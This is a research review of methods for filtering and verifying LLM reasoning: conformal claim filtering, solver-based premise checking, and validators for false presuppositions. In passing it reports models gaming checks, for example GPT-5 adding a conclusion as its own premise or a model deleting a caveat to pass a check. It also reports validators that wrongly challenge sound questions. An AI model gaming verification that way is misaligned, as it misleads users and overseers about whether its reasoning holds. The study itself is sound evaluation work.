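With 19 answers and a target of 10%, this is the 18th threshold. If a new answer comes from the same source as the other 19, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim in the new answer is true.

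The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then remove many true claims. An empty answer counts as correct, so the target differs from selective risk, which is the error rate among non-empty answers. If the filter left 50 of 100 answers empty and 10 of the others contained an error, the method would meet its 10% target, although 20% of the non-empty answers would be wrong.

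Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 inputs from each of three datasets and personally checked the claims. For short biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without an error from less than a third to about 80%. For mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which roughly means that the new inputs are drawn in the same way as the calibration examples. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system calibrated on a mixture of topics could have an error rate well above the target on one of them, and a small calibration set can give a threshold that is too lenient. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on random halves of the 50 inputs, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

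The guarantee also depends on the labels. If an entailment model replaced the human checkers, the method would limit how often the filtered answers disagreed with that model, and any claim the model wrongly accepted would count as correct. Calibration also can't make an uninformative confidence score useful. If the condition audit's score ranks PubMedQA answers as badly as it seems to, a calibrated threshold could reach a low error rate only by withholding most of them.

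### When one claim depends on another

Filtering claims separately can break a chain of reasoning. Suppose a solution to the complete pens problem contains three claims: Maya buys 4 pens, the pens cost 4 × $3 = $12, and she spends $17 in total. If the filter removes the first claim but keeps the second, the remaining solution uses a number with no source.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which each remaining claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. This is close to the standard for a premise audit, where every statement must be either given or inferred. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. The filter then removes claims whose risk exceeds a calibrated threshold, along with everything that depends on them.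 In the pens example, removing the number of pens would also remove the $12 and the $17.

On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions met the stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. But a coherent solution can stop before the answer, and with the target error at 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer.

The filtered solutions also gave the model a better starting point for a second attempt. With a 5% target, asking GPT to complete the filtered solutions cut its error rate from 28% to 10%. With solutions filtered claim by claim, the error rate fell only to 26%. Leaving a gap in the reasoning may do little harm if the start of the gap is clear.

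The guarantee that the error stays below the target needs only exchangeability and correct labels for whole solutions, so it holds even if the graphs are wrong. But the easier way to get those labels relies on the graphs, because people judge each claim assuming that the claims it depends on are true. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the approach to scientific text with graphs drawn by Claude, and also assumes that a suitable graph can be built for each output.

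Exchangeability is hard to maintain in practice because both users' questions and the models change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with thresholds calibrated on the claims from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. The guarantee did not reliably hold after this change. Some entailment-based scoring methods seemed to withstand it, but with much lower power, the ability to keep true claims.

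## Using a logic solver to find missing premises

A logic solver is a program that works out whether one formula follows from others. It avoids the mistakes that an entailment model, like the one in the condition audit, can make on any pair of sentences. If a conclusion doesn't follow, a premise is missing, and a language model can try to supply it. A model can still make mistakes when it translates sentences into formulas and when it judges whether the supplied premise is true.

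### Checking a finished chain of reasoning

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check a chain of thought that a model has already written. Their system, VeriCoT, therefore doesn't have to guess in advance which premises an answer will need, as Audit-of-Understanding does. It goes through the chain one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A solver called Z3 compares the formula with what the system has established so far. The step can follow from it, contradict it, or be independent of it (neither).
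3. If the step is independent, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the established facts.
4. The solver checks whether the step now follows. If it doesn't, VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".
5. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. A premise from a document must have support there, while a commonsense premise only has to be acceptable.

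A chain passes only if every step does.

Suppose a document says that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005, is Bob's son and lives with him. Does he qualify in 2023? This table adapts an example from Feng and colleagues.

| Step | First verdict | Premises supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005, is Bob's son and lives with him | independent | The same statement | question |
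| Bob is Charlie's parent | independent | A father is a parent; if Charlie is Bob's son, Bob is his father | common sense |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | independent | Nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year | common sense |
| Children of 18 or under who live with a parent qualify | independent | Children under 21 who live with a parent qualify | document |
| Charlie qualifies | follows | None | |

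The second step needs two premises because a solver treats "son", "father" and "parent" only as labels. It needs "A father is a parent" and also "If someone is Bob's son, then Bob is a father", which most people would never write down.

The solver also uses only the premises it has been given. If the third step had wrongly said "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would not report a contradiction, although Feng and colleagues write that it would. The age premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The step would be independent, and the model would look for a premise to support it. Finding the contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the fact that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

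### How much a pass tells us

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has artificial puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and SARA has questions about US tax law. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the rest |
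|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is informative on the artificial puzzles. On BioASQ, the difference is about four points and only 86 chains passed, so it could easily be due to chance. The system also rejected most of the chains that reached correct answers on BioASQ and SARA. Some of these rejections were probably right, since flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer, but nobody checked the rejected chains by hand, so the rate of wrong rejections (α) is unknown.

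Nearly all of the passes depend on supplying premises. Without this step, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. The quality of the premises therefore matters, but the only evidence of it comes from a language model acting as judge, which found 84–93% of the commonsense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 77–81% of them necessary. If a chain needs three commonsense premises, each with an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all three are acceptable only about 59% of the time.

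The tests also left out the ProofWriter questions whose correct answer is "unknown", which would have been the most useful here. The results therefore don't show how often VeriCoT would supply a premise that it should have left missing.

Feng and colleagues also showed the model its failed steps and asked it to revise the chain. Pass rates rose to 60% on ProofWriter, 33% on BioASQ and 25% on SARA, but accuracy barely changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. In one tax case, the model passed by deleting a remark that there might be jurisdictional implications, which VeriCoT couldn't translate because its formulas don't express possibilities. The deletion did no harm, but it shows how easily a model can pass by dropping a caveat.

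The checks were somewhat more useful for choosing training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on chains written by Claude. Training on chains that passed the checks gave 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter and 79.7% on BioASQ, compared with 47.3% and 78.5% for randomly chosen chains. Further training to prefer passing chains over failing ones raised the pass rates by about four points but changed accuracy by less than one point.

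### Adding premises until the proof works

*Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenIKLR, which starts with a context and a conclusion and tries to build the missing part of the proof, whereas VeriCoT checks existing reasoning. In one example, the context says that a nail is made of iron, and the question is whether it conducts electricity. The solver can't prove that it does. A language model adds the premise "Iron can conduct electricity", but the proof still fails because no premise says that an object conducts electricity if its material does. The model adds that premise in the next round. The proof now works, a language model judges both added premises true, and the system answers "true".

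The system makes up to four such attempts. In each, the language model sees the failed proof and supplies one to four premises. If the solver finds a proof but the fact-checking model rejects a premise, the loop continues. If at least three attempts produce proofs but none passes the fact check, the system answers "false". Otherwise, it falls back on ordinary chain of thought. The "false" rule is questionable, because failing to find true premises for a conclusion is only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

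Mo and colleagues made their test by removing premises from two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval. A premise could be removed only if GPT-4.1 classified it as real-world knowledge or common sense in at least five of six attempts. This is a reasonable test of whether a system can restore common knowledge. It provides little evidence about how a system handles problems like the pens problem, where the missing number isn't common knowledge and the system should leave the gap open.

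On FOLIO, with premises missing from 90% of the problems, OpenIKLR raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 83.4% with chain of thought to 90.8%. The gains on Multi-LogiEval look larger, but every method tested there scored below 70%. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores together imply that about 82% of the conclusions in that test are true, so always answering "true" would score about 82%.

The same scores show how often each method accepted true and false conclusions. The figure before each arrow is for chain of thought, and the figure after it is for OpenIKLR.

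| Model | Accuracy | True conclusions accepted | False conclusions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51% → 69% | 43% → 69% | 13% → 35% |
| GPT-5 | 53% → 67% | 45% → 72% | 11% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% → 67% | 45% → 73% | 24% → 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% → 62% | 33% → 66% | 25% → 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% → 70% | 45% → 73% | 15% → 44% |

OpenIKLR accepted many more true conclusions, but it also accepted two to five times as many false ones. Accuracy rose mainly because most of the conclusions were true. If half of them had been false, GPT-5's accuracy would have fallen from about 67% to 57%. The prompts probably contribute to the false acceptances, since they include instructions to find premises that let the solver infer "TRUE" but none to find premises that would prove the opposite. The tradeoff was much better on FOLIO, where DeepSeek-V3.2's acceptance rate rose from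 77% to 94% for true conclusions and only from 9% to 13% for false ones.

In ablations on Multi-LogiEval with DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy was 51.8% with only translation and a solver, hardly better than chain of thought. It was 59.0% with added premises but no solver check, 64.3% with the solver but no fact check, and 68.5% with all components. These comparisons have the same weakness as the main results, because a change that produces more "true" answers tends to raise accuracy on this test.

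### Why a convenient premise can prove almost anything

Suppose someone asks OpenIKLR whether Maya spends $14 in the original pens problem. The premise "Maya buys 3 pens" completes the proof. If they ask whether she spends $17, "Maya buys 4 pens" completes it. Both proofs are valid, and the solver rules out only totals that no number of pens can produce, such as $4.

If a conclusion is independent of the established facts, it doesn't contradict them, so a model can always supply the conclusion itself as the missing premise. That premise passes the consistency check and trivially implies the conclusion. The solver therefore can't rule it out, and the result depends on whoever judges the premise.

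This happens in one of Feng and colleagues' examples. The source says only that a section of the tax code applies to agricultural labor. One step claims that the section covers everyone who does such work, and the model supports this claim with a "commonsense" premise that has exactly the same formula, so the step passes. The premise may be a fair reading of the source, but it is a claim about tax law, and the solver's check provides no evidence for it.

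OpenIKLR's fact check isn't strict enough to rule this out, because its prompt accepts statements that are generally plausible, even if they have exceptions or can't be verified precisely. Mo and colleagues also ask for as few premises as possible. This keeps out irrelevant premises but doesn't prevent circularity, because the smallest set that proves a conclusion can be the conclusion alone. With Qwen3-235B on FOLIO, this instruction cut the average number of added premises from 11.2 to 1.8 and raised accuracy from 76% to 85%, but the share of premises rated factual fell from 98% to 81%, possibly because each premise has to be stronger when fewer are used to close the same gap.

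Contradictory premises can also prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the context says that the iron nail has a thick coating and does *not* conduct electricity. OpenIKLR's published algorithm would still request premises that prove it does. The two earlier premises would complete the proof, and each sounds true by itself, but together they contradict the context. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that would help. It replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still works. A formalized theorem prompted this check because its assumptions contradicted each other, even though it looked faithful when translated back into English.

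VeriCoT does check for consistency, but a set of premises can be consistent and still absurd. In a revised chain about delivering drugs through channels in cell membranes, the premises include these four:

- Cx43 channels let large molecules through.
- Every large molecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.
- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Nothing over 1,000 daltons gets through a connexin hemichannel.

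If any Cx43 channels exist, these premises can all be true only if no large molecules exist. The solver finds no contradiction because no formula states that large molecules exist.

### Errors in the translation

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translated formulas that a solver can't run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The first kind is easy to notice, but the second can produce a valid proof of a claim that isn't in the text.

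*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports both mistranslations and invented premises in proofs that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 303 logic problems. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made it the same formula as the conclusion. A language model acting as judge missed the change. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, although it then answered "uncertain".

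Models rarely did this when they translated and proved in one pass. The researchers also tried fixing the translation first, then asking for a proof that left the premises unchanged. GPT-5 still added premises in 105 of the cases they analysed, and in 59 of these it added the conclusion itself. A program can catch such additions by comparing the proof's premises with the fixed translation, but it can't catch a premise that was wrong from the start. The two-stage method also produced more wrong answers. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 wrongly proved a definite answer 13 times in 207 attempts with one pass, and 90 times with the two-stage method.

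A faithful translation of a contract carries the opposite risk of leaving out something every lawyer would assume. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statements followed from clauses in real non-disclosure agreements. One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled the data by this strict standard, 71 examples moved from "entailed" to "neutral" and only 14 moved the other way. Even then, two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and most disagreements were over whether an example was "entailed" or "neutral".

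In this study, using the solver reduced wrong acceptances but sometimes greatly increased other errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, it called a neutral statement entailed in 20.3% of all examples. When Z3 checked its translations instead, this fell to 3.9%, while the opposite error rose only from 2.5% to 5.4%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, wrong acceptances fell from 12.1% to 1.1%, but wrong rejections rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. Its overall accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, partly because nearly a quarter of its translations still didn't work after three rounds of repairs.

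### Linking steps without formal logic

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to link each step of a solution to the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it, without any translation. Suppose a solution to the complete pens problem says that four pens cost 4 × $3 = $13, that the notebook costs $5, and that the total is $13 + $5 = $18. The total depends on the two costs. Its addition is correct, but the cost of the pens is wrong, so the researchers call the total an "accumulation error".

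A model first checks the arithmetic in each step, then checks the step's logic using only the linked steps. A program follows the links to find steps that look correct but rely on a wrong one. The method looks for mistakes within a solution, not for information missing from the question. An invented number of pens might well pass, because no earlier step would contradict it.

The researchers tested this on solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4o had added errors to some of the solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. When they checked 71 samples by hand, the researchers disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels.

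On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the links, and 86% of the links it proposed were correct. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 90% and 69%. A missed link does more harm than a false one, because the checker then lacks something the step relies on. Asking about each pair of steps separately took more computation and produced more false links, often because the model included indirect dependencies.

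Using the links raised GPT-4o's average accuracy at classifying steps from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH. Much of the gain came from the program that follows the links. In incorrect GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors, but only from 48% to 55% on the original mistakes.

The stricter check also rejected more correct steps. On solutions without errors, accuracy fell in 27 of 28 comparisons across models and datasets. The drop was usually small for the larger models, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 65% on GSM8K. It had missed about a tenth of the links between steps on that dataset, and a correct step can look unsupported when the checker isn't given the step it came from.

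## What happens when the check rejects true premises

Most questions contain no false presupposition, so a validator that rejects true premises can spoil more answers than it improves. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues compared methods for catching false presuppositions and measured this harm by also scoring each method on questions whose presuppositions are all true.

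### Scoring both kinds of question

The researchers used four benchmarks, each with sound questions as well as questions like these:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Question with a false presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | Where in Southampton was the Titanic built? |
| CREPE | A Reddit forum | How can anything happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction? |
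| SynQA2 | Templates filled from Wikidata, an open database of facts | In which year did Anne Frank give birth to Goethe? |
| Cancer-Myth | Language models, with physicians checking | How can a man with colorectal cancer cope socially with a permanent colostomy? |

The baseline was direct answering, in which the model gets the question without any warning. Wang and colleagues compared it with five families of methods:

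- Warnings and yes-or-no checks. One prompt tells the model to look for errors before it answers. Another asks whether the question contains a false assumption, and the reply determines how the model answers.
- Prompt tuning. A program called GEPA keeps rewriting the prompt and retains the versions that score best, either on false-presupposition questions alone or on both kinds.
- Listing and checking presuppositions, as in the original 2021 pipeline but with a language model in place of the templates.
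- Disabling a few attention heads, internal components that an earlier study had linked to errors on false premises.
- Fine-tuning, or further training, on both kinds of question.

They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Depending on the setting, the models received no evidence, the four most relevant passages, or every passage collected for the question. In another setting, Gemini could search the web.

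Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 5. An answer to a false-presupposition question scores 1 if it ignores or reinforces the error and 5 if it identifies the error and explains it correctly. An answer to a sound question scores 1 if it alleges a false presupposition and 5 if it treats the question normally, even if the answer is wrong. The scale for sound questions therefore favours direct answering, which rarely challenges a premise.

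Three graduate students also scored a sample of answers, and a statistical test suggested that Gemini could replace any of them. The sample left out Cancer-Myth because scoring it takes medical knowledge.

### Methods that catch more also challenge more sound questions

The table shows Gemini's results on Cancer-Myth without passages. Scores of 4 and 5 count as corrections of a false presupposition, and scores of 1 and 2 on a sound question count as wrong challenges.

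| Method | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 29% | 0% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 3% |
| Warning to look for errors | 54% | 27% |
| List and check presuppositions | 57% | 32% |
| PreWoMe | 88% | 38% |
| Yes-or-no check | 92% | 95% |
| Prompt tuned on false presuppositions only | 97% | 75% |

PreWoMe, the method from Han and colleagues, also lists the question's presuppositions, but the model then writes feedback on the question instead of judging each presupposition true or false.

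Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in almost every setting. To estimate its effect on real use, they weighted the two scores by how often each kind of question occurs, using 13% for false presuppositions:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

They report that direct answering was the best method on this measure and the yes-or-no check the worst. But for Gemini on Cancer-Myth, direct answering had a negligible lead over the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. Both averaged about 4.65 out of 5 in their published scores across the four evidence settings.

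The trade-off was also much smaller on questions real people had asked. On (QA)² with web search, PreWoMe raised the share of false-presupposition questions that received full marks from 82% to 90%, while the share of sound questions that received full marks fell from 99% to 94%.

The most extreme result came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B for Cancer-Myth, after which the model challenged every sound question in the test. The benchmark has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers trained the model on cancer questions with false presuppositions and sound questions about general science. The model may have learned that any question about cancer contains a mistake.

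### Testing the validator alone

A wrong challenge could come from a badly written list of presuppositions or from a validator that rejects a good one. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues skipped the listing step and gave the validator correctly stated presuppositions. They built these from the database facts behind each question for SynQA2, and one of the researchers wrote them by hand for the sound Cancer-Myth questions.

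These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Evidence | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted | SynQA2: false rejected | SynQA2: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| None, with reasoning | 98.0% | 21.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% |
| Four passages | 95.0% | 26.7% | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| Four passages, with reasoning | 96.0% | 17.2% | 95.7% | 53.0% |
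| All passages | 98.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| All passages, with reasoning | 96.0% | 12.9% | 96.7% | 51.0% |
| Web search | 96.0% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Web search, with reasoning | 98.0% | 20.7% | 93.7% | 76.0% |

Gemini rejected nearly all the false presuppositions, but on Cancer-Myth it also rejected at least two-thirds of the true ones. Without passages, it wrongly rejected 67.2% of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth (α) and wrongly accepted 7% of the false ones (β). On SynQA2 with web search, α was 23.7% and β was 6.3%. Computing Abdaljalil and colleagues' bound on excess risk requires both rates.

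Gemini became stricter when it was given passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does better with its own knowledge, or with a web search that can find more relevant pages, than with the passages they collected. Small models gained from a few passages but not from many. Llama 3 8B accepted 22.7% of the true SynQA2 presuppositions with no passages, 44.3% with four and 12.7% with all of them. Medical training didn't solve the problem either, since a clinical version of Llama accepted at most 32.8% of the true presuppositions on Cancer-Myth.

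Reasoning before the verdict also lowered the acceptance of true presuppositions in every setting, although the change was negligible on SynQA2 with web search. This is possibly because a model that reasons longer finds more exceptions and gaps in the evidence. The drop may complicate the case for reasoning models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 36.5% to 55.2% when the question presupposed the claim most strongly, but a model that had only become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, would also do better on false claims.

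The prompt probably causes some of the wrong rejections. It allows only a one-word answer, "true" or "false", so the validator can't mark a premise as uncertain. Many true statements in SynQA2 are probably obscure, whereas a false one such as "Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe" is easy to reject. A validator that answers "false" whenever it lacks proof would produce roughly this pattern, and Wang and colleagues conclude that theirs rejects presuppositions it can't verify. A third verdict, "unverified", would let the answering model mention a doubt without telling users they are wrong.

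### The sound Cancer-Myth questions are not ordinary questions

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write patients' questions based on 994 common myths about cancer. They kept questions that a model had answered without correcting the myth, and physicians then reviewed a selection. The physicians confirmed both the false presupposition and its correction in 585 questions. They found no false presupposition in another 150, which became the sound questions. Because these too were written to contain a false presupposition, they are harder to judge than most patients' questions.

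In one of these questions, a man asks about surrogacy agencies after an oncologist has strongly recommended that his pregnant wife, who has breast cancer, end her pregnancy. Wang and colleagues give the presupposition as ending the pregnancy being recommended for breast cancer treatment, which is true of this doctor's advice but doubtful as a general medical claim. The published checking prompt contains the presupposition without the question, so a validator could reasonably reject the presupposition. The 32.8% acceptance rate therefore probably makes Gemini look worse than it is. SynQA2 is better evidence about the validator because its labels come from a database, although its questions are artificial.

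Zhu and colleagues had already found the trade-off with other models. Tuning the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 41% to 88% on the myths but lowered it from 96% to 68% on the sound questions. It also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 92% to 85%. Adding an agent to watch for false presuppositions to a team of GPT-4o agents raised accuracy on the myths from 2% to 81% but lowered it on the sound questions from 90% to 35%.

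### Twelve correct objections and 21 wrong ones

Whether such a validator is worth using depends on how many questions have false presuppositions. The calculations from here through the discussion of stakes are this report's own and use the published error rates. They assume at first that every question has one presupposition and that a correct objection does as much good as a wrong one does harm.

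Take 100 questions, 13 of them with a false presupposition, and the SynQA2 validator with web search:

correct objections = 13 × 0.937 ≈ 12

wrong objections = 87 × 0.237 ≈ 21

The validator is right about most sound questions, but nearly two-thirds of its objections are wrong because sound questions are so much more common. Correct and wrong objections are equally common when about 20% of questions have a false presupposition. Without passages, the Cancer-Myth validator would make about 12 correct objections and 58 wrong ones, and the two would be equally common when 42% of questions had a false presupposition.

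The 13% is uncertain because it comes from only 100 chatbot questions, which Wang and colleagues labelled from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 8% to 21%. At 8%, the SynQA2 validator would make about 7 correct objections and 22 wrong ones. At 21%, it would make about 20 correct objections and 19 wrong ones, so the two are about equal only at the upper end of the interval.

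The labels are also uncertain, because a second annotator disagreed about 15 of the 100 questions, more than the number counted as having false presuppositions. The annotators also discarded questions they couldn't label without specialist knowledge. The researchers note that false presuppositions may be more common in medicine and law, where users know less about the subject.

### A model that simply answers already catches some errors

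Counting the validator's correct and wrong objections amounts to comparing it with a system that never objects, but a model that answers directly sometimes corrects the user anyway. On SynQA2 with web search, Gemini corrected 89% of false presuppositions when it answered directly and 93% when it listed and checked the presuppositions first. Listing and checking also raised wrong challenges from 9% to 23%.

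The next table applies the same 13% share to Gemini's answers. The last column shows how many times worse a missed false presupposition would have to be than a wrong challenge for the method to do as well as direct answering. These ratios are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

| Benchmark and evidence | Method | Corrections per 100 questions | Wrong challenges per 100 questions | Break-even ratio |
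|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynQA2, web search | Direct answering | 11.6 | 7.8 | – |
| | List and check | 12.1 | 20.0 | 23 |
| Cancer-Myth, no passages | Direct answering | 3.8 | 0 | – |
| | Prompt tuned on both kinds | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| | List and check | 7.4 | 27.8 | 8 |
| CREPE, four passages | Direct answering | 6.8 | 0 | – |
| | PreWoMe | 9.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

On SynQA2, listing and checking presuppositions produces about 0.5 more corrections and 12 more wrong challenges per 100 questions. With a correction and a wrong challenge weighted equally, the method would break even only if about 78% of questions had false presuppositions.

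PreWoMe seems worthwhile on CREPE, but much of its benefit there comes from undoing the harm the passages caused. Gemini corrected 71% of CREPE's false presuppositions when it answered directly without passages, but only 52% with four passages. PreWoMe corrected 72–74% either way. On this benchmark, leaving out the passages would have helped almost as much as adding the check, and answering without them produced almost no wrong challenges.

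### Several presuppositions in one question

Many questions have more than one presupposition. The templates in the original pipeline produced about three per question. If a validator wrongly rejects each true presupposition with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one of k is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 0.237, this is 42% for two presuppositions and 56% for three. If every question had three, the validator would reject about 48 of the 87 sound questions instead of 21, or fewer if its errors were correlated. When one presupposition is false, a longer list also makes the validator more likely to reject something, but it may reject the wrong one.

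This is an argument for checking only the presuppositions that affect the answer. The checking prompts make that harder because they have the answering model correct every presupposition the validator rejects, including any that don't affect the answer.

### When a missed error is worse than a wrong challenge

In medicine, missing a false presupposition can be much worse than objecting unnecessarily. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a person whose mother has advanced lymphoma and who has heard from her companions that she will get no treatment. The model describes palliative care without mentioning that advanced lymphoma can be treatable and sometimes curable. If the family believes the disease is untreatable, she may miss out on effective treatment.

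The SynQA2 validator is better than never objecting if a missed false premise is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong objection. On Cancer-Myth, listing and checking premises has to beat direct answering, which raises the required ratio to about 8. The lymphoma case could plausibly reach that ratio. If 30% of cancer patients' questions had false presuppositions, the required ratio would fall to about 2.7.

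Wrong challenges can also do serious harm in medicine. If a chatbot disputes the oncologist's advice in the surrogacy question, a patient might lose trust in a sound recommendation. Besides direct answering, another alternative is the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. Compared with that prompt, listing and checking produces less than one extra correction per 100 questions and about 25 more wrong challenges. It would be the better choice only if a miss were nearly 30 times as bad as a wrong challenge.

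### Checking only suspicious questions

A system could also reserve the check for questions that seem likely to need it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this with open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Telling a model to check premises made it challenge sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a question had a false presupposition. Giving the premise-checking instruction only when the probe flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were correct.

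The probe is far from reliable. When it compared a CREPE question with a sound premise to one with a false presupposition, it ranked the latter as more suspicious about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence in their own answers did little better than guessing. A probe also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

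Wagner's results are more mixed than Wang and colleagues suggest when they cite them as evidence that language models have a strong tendency to reject presuppositions, true or false. When asked directly whether a question's premises were sound, the models mostly answered yes, even when the premises were false. Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false presuppositions. So whether a validator is too strict or too lenient seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

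### Stronger models in 2026

Wang and colleagues included only one large commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, in their comparison, and nobody seems to have tested the same methods on the newest models. Other studies from 2026 suggest that strong models rarely challenge sound requests unless a prompt tells them to look for problems.

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests for recommendations. In one flawed request, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. Without any instruction to check, the models wrongly challenged only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%. They detected about half of the flawed ones, and the best model detected only 60%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the same imbalance for a small model that runs on the user's device. The model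 refused 0.7% of answerable questions but made up answers to 69% of those with false premises.

A validator can catch false premises without rejecting true ones when the question contains all the information it needs. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about a steel beam under a stated load or a disk spinning at a stated speed. Half of the designs were impossible because the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, which a model could work out from the numbers provided. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main test and none of the 38 valid ones.

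Eleven of the 12 models flagged none of the 38 valid designs in that test, but GPT-6-Luna flagged 18. In a later experiment, GPT-6-Luna flagged at least half of the valid disks when it had to solve the whole problem, but none when asked only whether the disk could reach the stated speed. On that narrower question, which is close to the validation step of a premise audit, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged no valid disks and missed no invalid ones.

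Prompts that encourage caution can still make newer models too strict. When Yang and Wang told the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points and a correct one would gain one, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and none of the valid ones. But with the same prompt, Haiku 5.5 flagged 16 of 20 valid beams.

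## What happens when an unsupported premise is useful

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the validator's main fault was rejecting true premises. Premise audits are meant to prevent the opposite error, accepting an invented fact and using it in the answer. An invented fact is more dangerous when it affects the answer. Adding "Maya comes from Ohio" to the pens problem doesn't change the total, but adding "Maya buys 3 pens" supplies the number missing from the calculation. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (October 2026), Naveen Madiraju tested whether language models flag an unsupported premise less often when they can calculate with it.

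### Jones's birthplace and Jones's price

One word problem involves someone called Jones and 14 items, with no mention of money. In one version, the question begins "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asks for the total in dollars. The model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. In the other version, the question begins "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". The model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without noting that the problem gave no price.

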